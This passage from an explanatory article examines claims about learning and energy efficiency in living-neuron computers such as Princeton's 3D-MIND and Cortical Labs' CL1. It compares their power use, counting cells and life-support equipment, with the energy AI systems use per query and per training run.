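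Reassigning the moves adds less evidence than it seems to. There are six ways to match three groups of electrodes with three moves, and at each step exactly two of them give the right answer, so the six scores must add up to 200%. If the true arrangement scores 53%, the other five must average 29%, whatever the neurons are doing.

Selection is a bigger concern, because Zhou and colleagues picked the best 1% of settings by their performance in the same experiments that supplied these scores. The best of many noisy results will look good partly by luck. Luck would also help explain why the worst 1% fell from 21% to 16%. The researchers report that learning recurred when they applied their best settings to different cultures in other sessions, which is the right check, but they don't give separate scores for it.

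The researchers also compared the cultures with a small reinforcement learning program, a deep Q-network. With the same number of steps, the cultures scored about 1.2 times as high as the program, which needed at least four times as many episodes to match that score. The program reached about 75% of the maximum score when given up to 200 times as many episodes.

A much simpler system, a direct connection from the sensor to the controls, would beat both at matching the sensor. Each of the sensor's three readings corresponds to one of the three moves, so the connection would be right every time, compared with 53% for the best cultures. However, it couldn't learn anything, and the experiment was designed to test learning.

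## Counting the energy

A culture that doesn't improve accuracy could still be worth using if it saved enough energy. The usual evidence for such savings is Fu's remark, in Princeton's announcement, that the brain uses "about one millionth" of the power that today's AI systems use for similar tasks.

Fu was talking about a whole human brain, not 3D-MIND, and the brain has about 1.2 million times as many neurons. The ratio also depends heavily on the AI system and the task, which Fu didn't specify.

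### Which AI system, and which task?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI system that used a million times as much would draw 20 megawatts, about as much as an entire supercomputer. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives figures of 21 megawatts for the American supercomputer Frontier and only 12 watts for the brain. Frontier therefore draws 1.05 million times as much power as a 20-watt brain, or 1.75 million times as much as a 12-watt brain.

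Thomas Hartung, who studies computing with organoids at Johns Hopkins University, made the same comparison in AZoLifeSciences' *Efficient and powerful biological computing harnesses brain organoids* (2023). He said that Frontier overtook the computing capacity of a single brain in 2022, but with "a million times more energy". So Fu's ratio is about right if the AI system is Frontier and the task is to perform as many operations per second as a brain.

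But the comparison converts the brain's activity into the additions and multiplications engineers use to rate computers, rather than testing Frontier and a person on the same problem. Zhou and colleagues quote an estimate of about 10¹⁸ operations per second for the brain, but point out that neurons don't do arithmetic this way and that nobody knows exactly how they compute. If the true figure were a tenth of that, a machine a tenth the size of Frontier would match the brain, and the ratio would be about 100,000.

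The ratio is far smaller for a task that people and AI systems both do, such as answering a question. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said a ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, according to Fortune (2026). That is 1,224 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute. To use only a millionth of that energy, the brain would have to answer in 61 microseconds, much less than a single spike takes.

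The two ratios differ so much because a large computer serves many people at once. At 0.34 watt-hours per query, 20 megawatts could power about 16,000 queries per second.

Altman has argued nearly the opposite of Fu, that AI has "probably" already caught up with people in energy per answer, leaving aside the energy for training. For short written answers this seems plausible, but it depends on what counts as the person's energy. *The restless brain* reports that the brain accounts for 20% of the body's energy use, and that a task often adds less than 5% to what the brain uses at rest. For a question that takes a person one minute, this gives:

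| What counts as the person's energy | Energy (joules) | ChatGPT query as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extra energy for the task, at 5% | 60 | 20 |
| The whole brain | 1,200 | 1 |
| The whole body | 6,000 | 0.2 |

Queries also vary in energy use. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, list medians of 0.24 watt-hours from Google and 0.31 from Microsoft Research. But in their model of how universities use AI, the most demanding 10% of requests take about 60% of the electricity, so a typical query is a poor guide to the total. Long answers are a major reason. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that energy rises roughly in proportion to output length.

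*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured the energy used by an ordinary computer's graphics chip. A very small language model used 99 joules per prompt, and a larger one that writes out long reasoning before it answers used 3,590. A brain uses 99 joules in 5 seconds and 3,590 joules in 3 minutes.

Including training raises the ratio, though not to a million. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took just under 1,300 megawatt-hours, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. That is around 370 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours or so that a 20-watt brain uses in 20 years. To reach a million, training a model would have to use 400 megawatts for a year. Newer models probably take far more energy to train than GPT-3 did, but millions of people can share one trained model, whereas each person has to learn separately.

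### What 70,000 neurons use

Dividing the brain's power equally among its neurons gives a first estimate for the culture in 3D-MIND:

20 watts / 86,000,000,000 neurons ≈ 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron

0.23 billionths of a watt × 70,000 neurons ≈ 16 microwatts

A 10-watt light bulb uses about 600,000 times as much power. But cultured neurons may differ from the average neuron in a brain. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which bring the average down. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* gives 15.55 kilocalories per day for a billion neurons in the cortex, or about 0.75 billionths of a watt each. At that rate, 70,000 neurons would use 53 microwatts. The paper applies the same rate to rats and humans, so the species may not matter much.

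The activity of the culture matters more. In rodent gray matter, spikes account for about 20% of the energy budget and their effects on receiving neurons for about 50%, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. That budget excludes basic cell maintenance. If a culture had half as much of both kinds of activity as a brain, it would use about 35% less energy. Heavy stimulation or a large number of glia would increase its energy use. The culture in 3D-MIND therefore probably uses between several microwatts and a hundred. Measuring how fast it consumes oxygen would give a better figure.

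Claims about the energy use of biological computers often count only the cells, or even use figures for a whole brain instead. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, calls such computers more efficient than any supercomputer, while conceding that "exact measures are scarce". The article's evidence is an analysis of rat brains suggesting that "the brain" uses 30 watts a day. Watts are already a rate, so "a day" is redundant, and no rat's brain could use 30 watts. The cortical figures above give about 0.02 watts for a rat's cortex.

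### The equipment around the cells

A full account also has to include the energy used by the incubator, the pumps, the amplifiers, the stimulation circuits, and the computer that detects the spikes and runs the readout.

The current that reaches the cells accounts for very little of this energy. The best settings in the navigation experiment by Zhou and colleagues used pulses of 2.5 microamperes lasting 40 or 80 microseconds. If we assume, for illustration, one volt, 80 microseconds in each direction, and 80 pulses per second at each of 50 electrodes, the pulses would deliver a total of 1.6 microwatts, far less than the circuits that produce them use.

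Zhou and colleagues also measured the power of 67 CL1 computers, Cortical Labs' commercial units that keep a culture alive and connect it to electronics for stimulating and recording. The median over two days was 22.7 watts, slightly more than a human brain uses. Each culture started with up to 200,000 neurons, and at the brain's average rate, that many would use 47 microwatts. The whole unit draws nearly half a million times that amount.

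*Beyond Silicon* (2026) likewise concludes that life support offsets the energy advantage of living tissue. A larger culture could spread the equipment's energy use over more neurons, but the cells' share of the total would rise slowly. If a CL1's equipment drew 22.7 watts no matter how many neurons it held, the culture would need about 98 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, for the cells to account for half of the total.

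The equipment would have to grow too. If every 200,000 neurons needed their own CL1, matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 430,000 units and 9.8 megawatts, almost half as much power as Frontier uses. Magliaro and Ahluwalia (2023), in *To brain or not to brain organoids*, warn that using organoids may take more power than the most powerful computers do. Their warning is plausible, though it may be too pessimistic, since engineers could insulate the cultures better and let many of them share heaters and pumps.

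Growing and replacing cultures also takes energy. Zhou and colleagues let theirs mature for 60 days after putting the neurons on the chips. If 20 cultures shared an incubator that averaged 100 watts, each would use 7.2 kilowatt-hours in that time. A CL1 uses about 100 kilowatt-hours in six months, which is as long as Cortical Labs expects its neurons to last, so growing the culture would add about 7%. If the culture were useful for only one month, growing it would add 43%. Freezers, nutrient fluid and failed cultures would add more.

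### Energy per correct answer

A fair comparison needs to count the useful work as well as the power. One suitable measure is the energy per correct answer:

E = (P · t + M / n) / a

where P is the average power of the whole system and t is the time it takes to give one answer. M is the energy used to prepare the system, including growing the culture and training the readout, n is the number of answers it gives before someone has to replace it, and a is the share of answers that are correct.

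The systems should reach the same accuracy before anyone compares their energy use, because guessing takes almost no energy. In a two-pattern test, a coin toss would identify half the trials correctly on average.

The public accounts of 3D-MIND give none of the quantities in the formula, but the navigation experiment allows a rough calculation. With the faster of the two best timings, the neurons received the sensor's signal for 2 seconds and feedback for 4, so each move took 6 seconds. At 22.7 watts, that is 136 joules. With the best settings, moves matched the sensor 53% of the time in the final episode, so each correct move used 258 joules. At the slower timing, it would be about 516.

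These figures leave out the energy used to grow the cultures and rest them between episodes. Even so, choosing correctly among three moves took more energy than the small language model's graphics chip used to write a complete reply. But most of the time was spent on feedback. If the culture could keep its skill without feedback, each correct move would take 86 joules at the faster timing. Zhou and colleagues designed the experiment to test learning, so they had little reason to save energy.

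### The biological rack in Singapore

On 6 August 2026, Cortical Labs, the data center operator DayOne and the National University of Singapore's medical school showed a rack of 20 CL1 units. The announcement from NUS Medicine (2026) describes biological computing as using "only a fraction of the power required by digital computers", but contains no energy figures or benchmark.

Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports the company's own figures of about 25 watts for one unit and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. Measurements by Zhou and colleagues support the first figure. The second seems to describe a larger rack than the one in Singapore, since ChannelLife gives 850 to 1,000 watts for 30 units. Twenty units at 25 watts each would draw 500 watts, plus whatever the shared equipment needs.

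Stan points out that an ordinary server rack draws several kilowatts and a dense AI rack can draw more than 100. The Singapore rack draws far less, but a rack that does less work should draw less power. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) notes that nobody has published a benchmark comparing the Singapore rack with regular servers, so its energy per correct answer is unknown.

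Published counts of the neurons in each unit also differ. IO+ gives 800,000, or 16 million for the rack, while Tom's Hardware gives 200,000, which would make 4 million. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) traces the higher count to the earlier DishBrain work. The lower count is probably closer, because Zhou and colleagues, many of whom work at Cortical Labs, put 200,000 neurons on each chip with mixed cell types. At 25 watts, a unit would use 125 microwatts per neuron with the lower count and 31 with the higher. Both figures are more than 100,000 times the average in a brain.

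Tom's Hardware also mentions a claim that the CL1 uses less energy than a calculator. That could be true of the neurons but not of the 25-watt unit, since a simple pocket calculator can run on a tiny solar cell.

### A small chip on the same task

A small conventional chip could do Princeton's two-pattern task by applying a linear readout directly to the input pulses, which takes about 50 multiplications with 50 electrodes. Suppose the chip draws 10 milliwatts and takes a millisecond, which is more time than so little arithmetic should need. Suppose also that a trial with neurons lasts one second and that the equipment draws as much power as a CL1.

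| System | Power | Time | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 neurons, without equipment | 16 microwatts | 1 second | 16 microjoules |
| Small chip, on only for the calculation | 10 milliwatts | 1 millisecond | 10 microjoules |
| Small chip, on for the whole trial | 10 milliwatts | 1 second | 10 millijoules |
| Neurons with equipment | 22.7 watts | 1 second | 22.7 joules |

On this task, the complete living system would use about 2,300 times as much energy as a silicon chip that stayed on throughout, and about 2.3 million times as much as one that switched on only for the calculation.

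More efficient life support wouldn't reverse this result, because the living system needs a similar chip anyway. A linear readout of 50 spike counts takes the same 50 multiplications as a readout of the pulses. The living system must also find the spikes first, which means processing 1.25 million samples for every second of recording (25,000 from each of 50 electrodes). Neurons can save energy only if they replace a calculation that would use more energy on silicon than the life support, recording and readout combined.

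Zhou and colleagues compare the CL1 with a graphics workstation that draws about 600 watts, but their navigation task doesn't need one. The rival program in their experiment had only eight units in its hidden layer. If its only input was the sensor reading, each decision took a few dozen multiplications, which the small chip could do easily.

The case for neurons is stronger for much larger networks. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* notes that brain-inspired chips such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi run on milliwatts, but versions as complex as the cortex are projected to need kilowatts or megawatts. A living network of that complexity might use much less power, if engineers could supply it with oxygen and get it to do useful work. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that 3D-MIND is near that scale.

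### A moving target

Conventional AI is getting cheaper while biological computers develop. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September report from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question in under 18 months.

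This is a fall in cost rather than energy. Companies can charge a premium for a new ability and then lower the price as competitors catch up, even if each answer takes as much electricity as before. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the fall in cost that range from about threefold to a thousandfold per year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

But AI answers have probably become cheaper partly because of smaller models and more efficient chips, which also save energy. Even a much slower improvement would matter over the time biological computing may need to develop. Hartung suggested in 2023 that organoid computing could take decades. If the energy AI needs for a given task halved every year, a millionfold advantage for biological computing would disappear in 20 years.
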